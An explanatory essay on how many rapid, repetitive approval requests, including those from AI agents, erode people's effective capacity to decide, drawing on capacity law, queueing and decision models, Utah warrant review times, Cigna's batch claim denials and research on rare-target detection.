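# How the number, speed and repetition of approval requests weaken people's capacity to decide

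## Decision-making capacity and the conditions that temporarily reduce it

An approval request is any prompt, alert or form that asks a person to allow, refuse or confirm something before it goes ahead. Phones, websites, clinics and hospital prescribing systems all produce them. So do AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, called the principal, and ask for that person's permission before some steps. Asking makes sense only if the person who answers is able to decide. Medical law and ethics call this ability decision-making capacity, which means being able to understand, appreciate and reason about a particular decision, and to express a choice. People who clearly have this capacity may still decide badly, or barely decide at all, when they get many similar requests in quick succession.

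A software developer might use an AI agent that asks for approval before it deletes anything. The first request of the day, at 9:10, is to delete a folder of old log files. She opens the folder, sees only logs, checks the date on the newest one and approves. By 3:45 she has answered fifty-nine requests. The sixtieth has the same layout and the same two buttons, but the folder it names holds the only backup of a customer database. She approves it in under a second. Nothing medically significant has happened to her since the morning. She knows what a backup is, and if a colleague had asked her at that moment whether to delete this one, she would have said no.

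### The four abilities

The usual account of decision-making capacity comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who divided it into four abilities. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), considers their account the closest thing medicine has to a standard model. Appelbaum's *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007) lists questions a doctor can ask a patient to test each ability. The same questions can be put, with very little change, to someone facing their sixtieth approval request.

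Understanding means grasping the relevant facts. Doctors test it by asking patients to explain the treatment in their own words, since people can repeat a sentence without understanding it. The developer would need to be able to say something like "it will erase the backups and I can't get them back". If she could only read out the folder's name, or thought that deleting a folder meant archiving it, she would fail the test.

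Appreciation is believing that those facts are true of oneself. Hawkins gives the example of a man with psychosis in intensive care who understands that the doctors are telling him he is seriously ill but believes that he is fine and that they are not really doctors. The developer would fail in the same way if she could explain what the command does but was convinced, against all the evidence, that her computer was a stage prop. Mistaking one folder for another would not count. In the clinic, the common causes of failed appreciation are delusion and pathological denial.

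Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences. Appelbaum tests it by asking what makes the chosen option better than the alternative. The developer can approve, refuse, or tell the agent to move the folder to another disk. Someone who lacked this ability might describe all three options but be unable to compare them. Asked why she approved, she would only repeat that the disk was nearly full. The standard is low and concerns how a person reaches a choice, so patients are free to choose things that everyone around them thinks unreasonable.

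The developer would lack the ability to express a choice if she froze over the two buttons, or approved, cancelled and approved again without settling. This is almost never the problem with approval prompts. A click expresses a choice very clearly, but it is no evidence of the other three abilities.

Hawkins agrees that a person needs all four abilities but denies that having them is always enough. Her example is a man with anorexia who knows that he is ill and may die, and says he would rather die than gain weight. He passes every test, but she thinks he should not count as able to decide. The developer's case is different, because nobody would doubt her abilities or her values. She had all four abilities at a quarter to four but used only one of them.

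It is also hard to judge from outside whether someone is deciding competently. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed about the patients' competence no more often than chance. Giving physicians specific legal standards to apply raised agreement from 0.14 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another study estimated that as many as 48 per cent of 302 medical inpatients were not competent to consent to treatment, and that their clinical teams had recognised this in only about a quarter of those patients. The best-known structured interview for assessing capacity takes roughly twenty minutes to give and score. Sixty such interviews would take twenty hours, so everyone presumes capacity when an approval prompt appears.

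### One decision at one time

Capacity is now assessed for a specific decision at a particular time and in a particular context, whereas doctors and lawyers once treated it as a general property of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes the modern view as almost universally accepted. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies the same rule in England and Wales. According to its official notes, the test focuses on the moment and the matter at hand, "not on any theoretical ability to make decisions generally". A partial or temporary loss of capacity still counts.

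The statutory guidance, the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* of 2007, includes the example of Luke, a young man with a brain injury who needs surgery on his leg. On the early morning ward round, the surgeon explains the operation and asks for his signature, but Luke gets angry and will not discuss it. His nurse knows that he is more alert later in the day and does better one-to-one. After lunch she takes him to a private room and goes through the same information, and he understands all of it. Luke is able to decide about the operation, but the early hour and the people present on the ward round had prevented him from doing so.

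The practical advice in the Code follows from cases like his. Helpers should take one decision at a time so as not to tire or confuse the person, avoid rushing, choose a quiet place and the time of day when the person is most alert, and challenge time limits that serve no purpose. The Scottish Government's *Adults with incapacity* (2008) gives much the same advice and adds that pain, drowsiness from medicine or a short illness is likely to compromise capacity for as long as it lasts. Both documents concern people whose capacity is already in question, but the developer's working conditions that afternoon went against almost all of this advice. She made sixty decisions, each whenever the agent happened to reach it. Each one interrupted something else, and the agent sat idle until she answered.

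How much capacity a person needs depends on what is at stake. Decision-making abilities come in degrees, but a judgment of capacity has to be yes or no, because someone must have the final say. Appelbaum defends a "sliding scale", on which a person needs more capacity when the likely consequences are more serious before others should treat the decision as theirs, though some philosophers reject the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same when a place at chef school depends on the next omelette, but it may be fair to require a higher success rate. Similarly, a glance may be enough before approving the deletion of a folder of old logs but far too little before approving the deletion of the only backup.

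### *Re T* and *Re MB*

Two English cases from the 1990s established that ordinary adults can lose capacity for a short while.

Miss T was about twenty and 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident on 1 July 1992. By the weekend she was in hospital with pneumonia, in severe pain, on oxygen and the narcotic painkiller pethidine, and had gone a night without rest. On Sunday afternoon, after time alone with her mother, a fervent Jehovah's Witness, she told a nurse unprompted that she did not want a blood transfusion. Miss T did not belong to the faith herself. That night she went into labour, was alone with her mother again in an ambulance, and repeated the refusal. When she asked about alternatives, a doctor told her that other solutions existed but carried oxygen less well, and that caesareans did not often require a transfusion. A midwife then gave her a refusal form, which nobody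 read or explained to her, and she "simply signed blindly". The baby was stillborn. Miss T grew worse until she was sedated and on a ventilator, and her father and boyfriend went to court.

The trial judge changed his view of her capacity within two days. On the Wednesday night, the doctor told him by telephone that she had been drowsy and not fully rational, and the judge allowed the transfusion. At the full hearing on the Friday, the same doctor testified that her consciousness had been somewhat clouded but that she had answered him appropriately and without hesitation. The judge then found that she had been tired and in pain but capable of deciding. He still allowed treatment because her refusal, given after staff had reassured and misinformed her, did not cover an emergency that nobody had foreseen. He regarded the signed form as a refusal "in form only and not in reality".

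The Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Re T* (1992). All three judges held that there had been no valid refusal, but their reasons differed. Lord Donaldson, who presided, saw abundant evidence that Miss T had not been in a fit state to decide. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss declined to overturn the finding that she had been, and relied on the mother's influence over a sick daughter in pain. In general guidance to hospitals, Lord Donaldson wrote that adults who normally have capacity may lose it or have it reduced through "temporary factors", and he listed unconsciousness, confusion, shock, severe fatigue, pain and drugs. He said doctors must ask whether the patient's capacity at the time matched the gravity of the decision, and whether the patient means what he says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life". A very tired patient is less able to resist pressure.

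Fatigue is on the list, but the case does not establish that tiredness alone removes capacity. Miss T also had pneumonia, was on narcotics and was in labour, and the judge who heard the witnesses still thought she could decide.

The Court of Appeal case *Re MB* (1997) isolates a single cause much better. Miss MB, aged about 23, was 40 weeks pregnant with a baby lying feet first, and doctors put the risk to the child in a vaginal birth at 50 per cent. She wanted the caesarean they recommended and signed the consent form more than once, but she could not bear needles. She refused the injection, agreed to anaesthetic gas through a mask, withdrew her agreement, and agreed again. At nine in the evening on 18 February she got onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away. A judge authorised the operation within the hour, and the Court of Appeal heard her appeal at eleven that night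 and dismissed it at about one in the morning. The next day she signed another form, co-operated fully and had a healthy son.

A psychiatrist who had seen her that evening had no doubt that, away from the procedure itself, she understood why she needed the operation and consented to it. At the moment of panic, he said, "her fear dominated all", and she could not weigh the information and choose. The judges held that she had been temporarily incompetent. They repeated that the factors on Lord Donaldson's list "may completely erode capacity", and said that panic brought on by fear may do so too. But they said doctors must be satisfied that such a factor is operating so strongly that the person cannot decide, and that panic and indecision do not in themselves amount to incapacity.

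The developer comes nowhere near that threshold. She would also fall outside the present Act because it applies only where an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain causes the inability to decide. The barristers Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) point out in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* that the 2007 Code, which the government has never revised, has assessors look for the impairment first, whereas the Supreme Court has since held that they must first ask whether the person can make the decision. The order makes no difference here, because a long run of prompts is not an impairment of the brain. In law she had capacity all day, though whether her decisions were valid is a separate question.

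### Having an ability, being able to use it, and choosing not to

Effective capacity is the understanding and reasoning a person can bring to a request in the conditions in which it arrives. Miss MB's case shows how far it can fall below a person's general ability. She understood caesareans as well on the operating table as she had in the ward, but for some minutes she could not use that understanding. Although her case is extreme, having only three seconds to read a long command, or hearing a phone ring while reading it, can slightly reduce anyone's effective capacity.

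People often confuse three explanations of a bad approval. First, the person may lack the ability to judge the request. A principal who has never learned what a database is cannot judge a request to delete one, even in a quiet room. Second, the person may have the ability but be unable to use it at that moment, as Luke was on the morning ward round. Third, the person may be able to examine the request but choose not to, perhaps because the last fifty-nine were harmless, because she trusts the agent, or because it is late and she wants to go home. That choice may even be sensible. Lawyers also distinguish unwillingness from inability. Ruck Keene and colleagues warn assessors that being unable to express a stable preference is different from being able but unwilling to express one.

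All of these produce the same log entry, but they call for different remedies. Explanation helps the person who does not know what a database is. Time and quiet help Luke, but they would not help someone who has decided not to look and needs a reason to. This also suggests a rough test. If the developer sees the sixtieth request again the next morning, on its own, and refuses it at once, she had the ability, so the cause must be either the conditions or her choice. If she also had ten free minutes the previous afternoon and still clicked straight through, that would point towards choice or habituation, a weakening response to something that is repeated without consequence. Habituation does not fit comfortably under either conditions or choice, since nobody decides to stop noticing a warning.

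Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it, whatever the reason. A principal may do it because she is confused, is rushed, or trusts the requester.

### The basic measures

Researchers can seldom observe effective capacity directly, so they mostly count answers, using several common measures. Suppose the developer's agent makes 200 requests in a week, 4 of which would do harm. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is 2 per cent. The developer approves 190 requests and refuses 10, so her approval rate is 95 per cent. She refuses 3 of the 4 harmful requests, so her detection rate, the share of harmful requests that she refuses, is 75 per cent.

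Hospitals count overrides, which are clinicians' decisions to go ahead despite an alert. A doctor who sees 50 drug alerts in a shift and overrides 45 has an override rate of 90 per cent. Any of those overrides may have been right, for instance if the alert warned against combining two drugs that the patient had taken together for years without trouble. Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

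The detection rate comes closest to measuring what we want to know, but a principal who refuses everything scores 100 per cent. The rate therefore means little without the number of harmless requests she also refused, which was 7 in the developer's week. Calculating it also requires knowing which requests were harmful, and in ordinary use people tend to discover that late.

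## More requests than there is time to judge

Even a capable, conscientious reviewer will approve some requests without examining them if they arrive faster than she can judge them. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition for genuine review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of requests in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to judge one properly, and C is the time she has.

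Suppose the developer now runs several agents that together send her 200 requests a day, and she needs 45 seconds to judge each one. Judging them all would take 2.5 hours. If her other work leaves her only 30 minutes, she has 9 seconds per request. Naito calls the time available divided by the time needed, C/(V × L), the coverage ratio, and hers is one fifth.

She doesn't have to divide her time equally. She could spend the full 45 seconds on each of 40 requests and approve the other 160 without checking them. Spending nine seconds on every request looks more conscientious but may be worse, because if she needs ten seconds just to work out what a folder contains, she won't have time to judge any of the 200.

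The multiplication is correct, but L is hard to estimate. Naito, who writes mainly about patent offices, courts and academic journals, calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and offers no measurements of L or C. L also varies widely between requests. The old logs might take five seconds to judge and the only backup ten minutes, and the developer can't tell which is which until she starts looking.

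Naito worries more about growth. If V × L grows by 30 per cent a year and nothing else adds capacity, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 divided by ln 1.3). People who use agents can become overloaded much sooner, because starting another agent takes a minute and the time they have each day is fixed.

### Queues near full load

A reviewer can satisfy V × L ≤ C over a whole day and still fall badly behind, because requests do not arrive evenly. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, who could answer μ requests an hour if she never stopped, and requests that arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. The average time W that a request spends in the system, from its arrival to its answer, is then

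W = 1/(μ − λ).

To derive the formula, suppose a new request has on average N others ahead of it. Each takes an average of 1/μ hours to review, as does the new one, so W = (N + 1)/μ. (The request already under review counts in full because of the kind of random review times the model assumes.) N also equals λW. For example, if ten requests arrive every hour and each stays for half an hour, five are present on average. Substituting λW for N gives μW = λW + 1, so W = 1/(μ − λ).

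For a reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour, one a minute, the averages are:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of the time she is busy | Average time from arrival to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

Going from 50 to 58 arrivals an hour adds 16 per cent to her work and makes everyone wait five times as long. At 60 the queue grows without limit, even though she has exactly enough time on average. She cannot use a quiet spell at ten o'clock to review requests that arrive at eleven, and near full load she has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a burst.

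This gives her a strong reason to hurry. If the reviewer facing 58 requests an hour cuts her average review from 60 seconds to 50, she can handle 72 an hour, and the average wait drops from 30 minutes to just over 4. If she instead averages 62 seconds, she has practically no spare time and the backlog keeps growing all day. The people waiting notice a half-hour delay at once, but hardly anyone will notice that each review is ten seconds shorter until something goes wrong.

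The formula assumes that new requests keep coming whether or not she has answered the earlier ones. This fairly describes a court, or a developer with a dozen agents. A single agent that stops and waits for each answer cannot build up a queue, though its owner may feel much the same pressure from watching it sit idle. The figures are also long-run averages, which a reviewer near full load might take many hours to reach.

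### Speed against accuracy

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the right answer at an average speed v, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. When the total reaches a bound at +a she gives the right answer, and if it happens to hit −a first she gives the wrong one. The bound a is therefore the amount of evidence she insists on before answering. Her error rate is

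1/(1 + exp(2av/s²)).

With v and s both equal to 1 and a bound (a) of 1, she makes errors about 12 per cent of the time. If she lowers the bound to 0.25, the error rate rises to about 38 per cent. Her average decision time, given in this model by (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), falls from 0.76 units to 0.06. She decides about twelve times as fast but makes about three times as many mistakes, a trade-off that can seem well worthwhile to someone with a queue of requests.

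Extra time helps only if she is taking in evidence. If v is zero, her error rate is one half wherever she sets the bound. This happens when she isn't paying attention, or when the prompt leaves out the one fact that matters, such as whether another copy of the backup exists.

Researchers mostly apply the model to choices that take a second or two, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. Judging a command that deletes files is different, because one discovery can settle the matter. The 12 and 38 per cent figures therefore illustrate the trade-off and are not predictions of anyone's approvals.

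### Search warrants in Utah

Search warrant reviews provide an unusually detailed record of hurried approval. Police in the United States usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone. The officer submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge must decide whether it establishes probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In Utah, officers apply through an electronic system that records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides.

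de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed 33,465 applications that 119 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. Leaving aside those that officers withdrew, judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent in the end. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and a tenth of the approvals took 57 seconds or less. These times are, if anything, too generous, because the clock also ran while the judge dealt with the paperwork or was called away to something else.

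The median affidavit among the approved warrants was 979 words long, which takes an ordinary adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, and can skip passages they have seen hundreds of times. The researchers tested whether explanations like these could account for the short approval times. Excluding drink-driving cases, which are short and formulaic, raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions or near-duplicates also changed little. When the researchers counted only the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words, but many judges had still decided too quickly to have read even those. The correlation between the length of an affidavit and the time a judge spent on it was 0.069, close to zero. A regression that controlled for the type of case and the judge's background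 found that judges spent about one extra second for every ten additional words, but that is 600 words a minute, a skimming pace. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

They also examined forty warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument, so reading it in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute, faster than anyone reads. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that was meant for one suspect's phone but named no owner, so as written it allowed police to seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

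Still, the judges were not simply rubber-stamping applications. They turned down about 6 per cent of first applications, and some approved fewer than 80 per cent while colleagues in the same district approved nearly all. Refusals took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. Refusals might be expected to be faster, since a judge can refuse as soon as one essential element is missing but has to check all of them to approve. de Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it. In the drift-diffusion model, this amounts to starting the running total close to the "approve" bound, so that approvals come quickly and refusals slowly. Judges who refuse also have to give a reason before the clock stops, which could explain part of the gap.

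Workload is probably not the main reason judges approve warrants so quickly. The judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, and the number of applications per day rose by about 16 per cent a year. But the median approval time was around 2 minutes and 50 seconds both in the busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City and received about fifteen applications a day, and in the two quietest, which received fewer than one. Electronic filing did not create the habit either, since observers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985 recorded a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. More likely causes are trust in familiar officers, a low legal standard and the expectation of a prompt answer.

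The Utah Judiciary rejects the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio, for *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), that it had warned the researchers of inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, but it did not say what they were. It also said that, by its own figures, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The study's own average was about 9 minutes after the researchers removed seventeen extreme cases. Both sides' figures could be right, and half the warrants could still have taken three minutes or less, because a few applications that stay open for hours raise the average but barely change the median.

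### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a case in which volume ruled out individual review. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a Cigna doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

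According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Two months contain about forty working days, so even by doing nothing else for eight hours a day, that doctor could have spent only nine and a half seconds on each claim, too little to judge it properly however diligent the doctor was.

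Nobody seems to have expected the doctors to be diligent, however. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more medical directors. An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had been better off paying for cheap tests. PxDx removed almost all of that cost because the doctor only had to sign. The Utah judges at least opened each application, whereas the Cigna doctors signed denials that had already been decided using the list.

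Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined was incorrect, and that denials affected only payment, because patients had already had their care. The reporters also followed one patient, a physician, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, but an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This was a single case, which the patient pursued for months. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so successful appeals are weak evidence of how many other denials were wrong.

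### What short review times prove

In an early ruling in March 2025, a federal judge allowed policyholders' claims that Cigna had broken its duty to have a medical director evaluate whether care was necessary, Courthouse News reported. The judge dismissed their claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but gave them permission to try again. They had not alleged enough facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A review of 1.2 seconds is good evidence that no doctor evaluated the claim, but not that the patient was entitled to the money. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm", and the case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides asked for later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

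A short review time limits how much a reviewer can have examined, and sometimes, as with the 46-second warrant, the time alone is enough to conclude that the review was inadequate. It isn't enough to conclude that the decision was wrong. Most police applications may well meet the standard, in which case a judge who approved them all without reading them would usually be right. A quick decision can also be well informed, for instance when an officer submits five nearly identical affidavits about five members of one group and the judge has just read the first. Long times are even weaker evidence of how carefully a judge reviewed an application, since it can sit open on a screen while the judge does something else.

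Testing whether haste causes mistakes requires an independent measure of which decisions were right. The Utah researchers had no such measure, because they did not know how many applications deserved approval and the state agencies had not kept the text of the refused ones. Naito cites better evidence from research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotions affect more than the time allowance, but these three changes are what one would expect if examiners with less time lean towards approval.

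### One urgent decision

A person can also have too little time to judge a single request. Doctors can treat many strokes with a drug that dissolves the clot, but only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and the drug works better the sooner they give it. In 2 to 3 per cent of patients it causes bleeding in the brain, and two thirds of those bleeds are fatal. The patient or a relative may therefore have a few minutes to weigh a good chance of recovery against a small chance of death.

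*Situationally-Sensitive Knowledge Translation and Relational Decision Making in Hyperacute Stroke* (Murtagh, Burges Watson and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 62 patients, relatives and clinicians from three stroke units in north-east England. One relative remembered hearing that they had ten minutes to sort things out, then about three possible outcomes, one of them fatal, and then that seven minutes were left. Another thought she had been taking it all in but was too worried about the patient. A third said of the doctor's explanation, "It is just like the big words stick out". Most of the patients could not fully recall what they had been told.

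These people were trying as hard as they could to follow and couldn't, much like Miss MB on the operating table, though their fear was less extreme. But the interviews took place about a week after the stroke, so they are better evidence of what people remembered than of what they had understood at the time.

Clinicians could not move the deadline, but they found ways to use the time better. They gave the information in small instalments, which the researchers call drip feeding, so that families could think in between. One relative who understood the treatment reasonably well described one doctor mentioning the time limit and another coming back later to explain what the drug did. Clinicians also guided the choice. Families became more uncertain and anxious when staff set out the options neutrally, and a doctor's evident confidence reassured them. But a doctor who guides the choice does some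 of the reasoning that consent is supposed to leave to the family. Most of those interviewed accepted this, provided that the doctor listened to them and did not talk down to them.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making psychological state and characteristic of proxies of thrombolytic patients*, studied 231 relatives who signed for stroke patients' thrombolysis at one hospital in China, where the law requires written consent. The median time from the start of the consent talk to the signature was 9 minutes, with a range of 1.5 to 38. Guo and colleagues quote an estimate that a stroke patient loses 1.9 million neurons a minute, which comes to about 17 million in 9 minutes.

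The relatives scored 49 on a standard anxiety scale, against about 39 for the general population in China. On a questionnaire about how informed, supported and certain they felt, 55 per cent scored in the range that indicates a conflicted decision. Relatives who trusted their doctors more felt much less conflict (correlation −0.68). The more anxious ones took slightly longer to decide (0.21), so fear did not simply rush people into signing. However, Guo and colleagues included only relatives who had agreed to the treatment, and they measured how people felt about the decision, not how well they understood it.

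## Rare dangers and long sessions

Even a reviewer with all the time she needs may approve requests unread, because reading them so seldom changes her answer. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, reading it would reveal the harm with probability d, the harm would cost H, and reading costs c. Reading then prevents an average loss of p × d × H, so it pays when

p × d × H > c.

The developer's 45-second review costs $0.50 if her time is worth $40 an hour. Suppose she would catch four out of five harmful requests by reading them (d = 0.8), and each one she let through would cost $1,000 to fix. Reading would then save an average of 80 cents per request if 1 in 1,000 were harmful, but only 8 cents if 1 in 10,000 were. She breaks even at 1 in 1,600, and below that rate reading costs more than it saves.

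If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a developer who gets 200 requests a day and approves them all without reading would approve a harmful one about once every fifty working days. Reading all 10,000 would cost $5,000 of her time and prevent $800 of damage on average. A careful reader would also have approved the other 9,999.

She doesn't know p, though, and her own experience is a poor guide to it. Suppose she has approved 500 requests without trouble. The chance of that is 95 per cent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and still 61 per cent at 1 in 1,000. She can't tell from that record whether reading the requests is worth the effort.

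### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, made the same argument about computer security in general in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people ignore security advice because they have correctly noticed that the burden of following it outweighs the harm it prevents, not because they are lazy, as experts often suppose. He uses the test above, with p × d as the amount by which the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim.

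Herley's clearest example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. He took an estimate that 0.37 per cent of users fell for it each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up, or 2.2 minutes a year for the average user. Experts advised people to check web addresses for signs of a fake. Doing that for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so following the advice would take users 164 times as much time as phishing did, even if it worked perfectly. Phishing losses of $60 million a year came to only 33 cents for each of the 180 million American adults online, and banks usually refunded the victims.

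Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh costs and risks like this. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money and told them the chance that a "hacker" would empty it: 1, 20 or 50 per cent. The workers could reduce the risk by typing in a code from a text message at every login. More than half made the best choice for themselves, counting the time the codes took, and people chose better when the risk was higher. In the medium-risk games, 58 per cent chose well the first time and 69 per cent the second. People also tended to stick with their first choice. So users respond to costs and risks, but only roughly, and these users knew the exact odds, which approval prompts never include.

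Herley's argument also depends on H staying modest. If the agent asks to delete the only copy of a database worth $200,000, reading the request is worth the time even at a base rate of 1 in 300,000. Averages mislead when a single loss would bankrupt the company, because the time saved on thousands of other requests can't make up for it. A deleted backup also can't be recovered by any amount of work, whereas a phishing victim can repair the damage in ten hours.

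Who bears the loss also matters. A customer who ignores phishing advice acts sensibly from her own point of view because the bank refunds her, however much the bank loses. A mistaken deletion might give a developer an unpleasant afternoon, equivalent to losing $200, but cost her customers $50,000. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reading the request saves her 16 cents and her customers $40 on average. If she considers only herself, she will skip reading it, and her customers would have good reason to object. Herley added a note to the paper warning users not to take it as a recommendation to ignore security advice, and he admitted that nobody knew how often most attacks succeed.

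### The threshold for refusing

The developer must also decide how suspicious a request has to look before she refuses it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, assumes that each request gives her some impression of danger. Harmful requests look more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but a harmless clean-up can look alarming and a disastrous deletion can look routine. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and her threshold is how strong the impression must be before she refuses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

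Let E be the number of times likelier her impression would be if the request were harmful than if it were harmless. Let R be the cost of refusing a harmless request, such as the time it takes to sort out the agent's stalled work. The best policy is to refuse when

E > ((1 − p)/p) × (R/H).

The first fraction is the odds that a request is harmless. As harm becomes rarer, these odds rise, and so does the threshold. The table shows the effect on an ideal reviewer when R is $5 and H is $1,000, assuming that impressions follow bell curves and that harmful requests look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones.

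| Harmful requests | Evidence needed to refuse (E) | Share of harmful requests she refuses | Share of harmless requests she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 91% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 58% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 17% | 0.2% |

Her detection rate falls from 91 per cent to 17 per cent, even though her sensitivity is the same in every row and she is following the best policy for the costs she faces. A low detection rate is therefore not proof of carelessness. If the possible loss is $100,000 instead of $1,000, the evidence she needs to refuse drops a hundredfold, and she should refuse far more often.

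### Experiments on rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which gives these figures, lists later experiments that found the same effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer on mammograms. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

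*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may be due to unfamiliarity, since players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Similarly, a principal reviewing approval requests may never have seen the kind of harmful request that eventually arrives.

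*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether the rarity of targets reduces people's sensitivity to them or raises their threshold for reporting one. When targets were rare, thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying results had usable data.

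The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly tells people they were right to say nothing was there. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets. A principal's feedback is lopsided because each time she approves a harmless request nothing goes wrong, which is a kind of confirmation, but when she approves a harmful one she may not find out for weeks.

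A raised threshold may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that most misses came from drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause, a habit of pressing the "no target" key too quickly. People who get a chance to correct their last answer in these searches can often catch the miss, so they must have seen the target. This would suggest that an undo button could sometimes help a reviewer who approved a request too quickly, if the action hadn't already done its damage.

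All of this evidence comes from experiments in which people searched pictures. Reading a command takes a different skill, because the reader has to work out what the command would do. Most of the experiments also set the base rate between 2 and 5 per cent, far above 1 in 10,000. The effect probably runs in the same direction for approval requests, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

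### False alarms

Rarity also makes warnings less reliable. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests the program flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct, so a person who dismisses every flag will be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

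Herley found an extreme case in certificate errors, the warnings that browsers show when a website cannot prove its identity. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. He concluded that practically all of them were false alarms from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match the site's name. Criminals avoided the warning by running their fake sites without any certificate. This complicates his case, because a warning that deterred every attack it covers would also produce only false alarms. Herley accepted that browsers could not simply drop the check, since attackers would then have a reason to try what it had been preventing.

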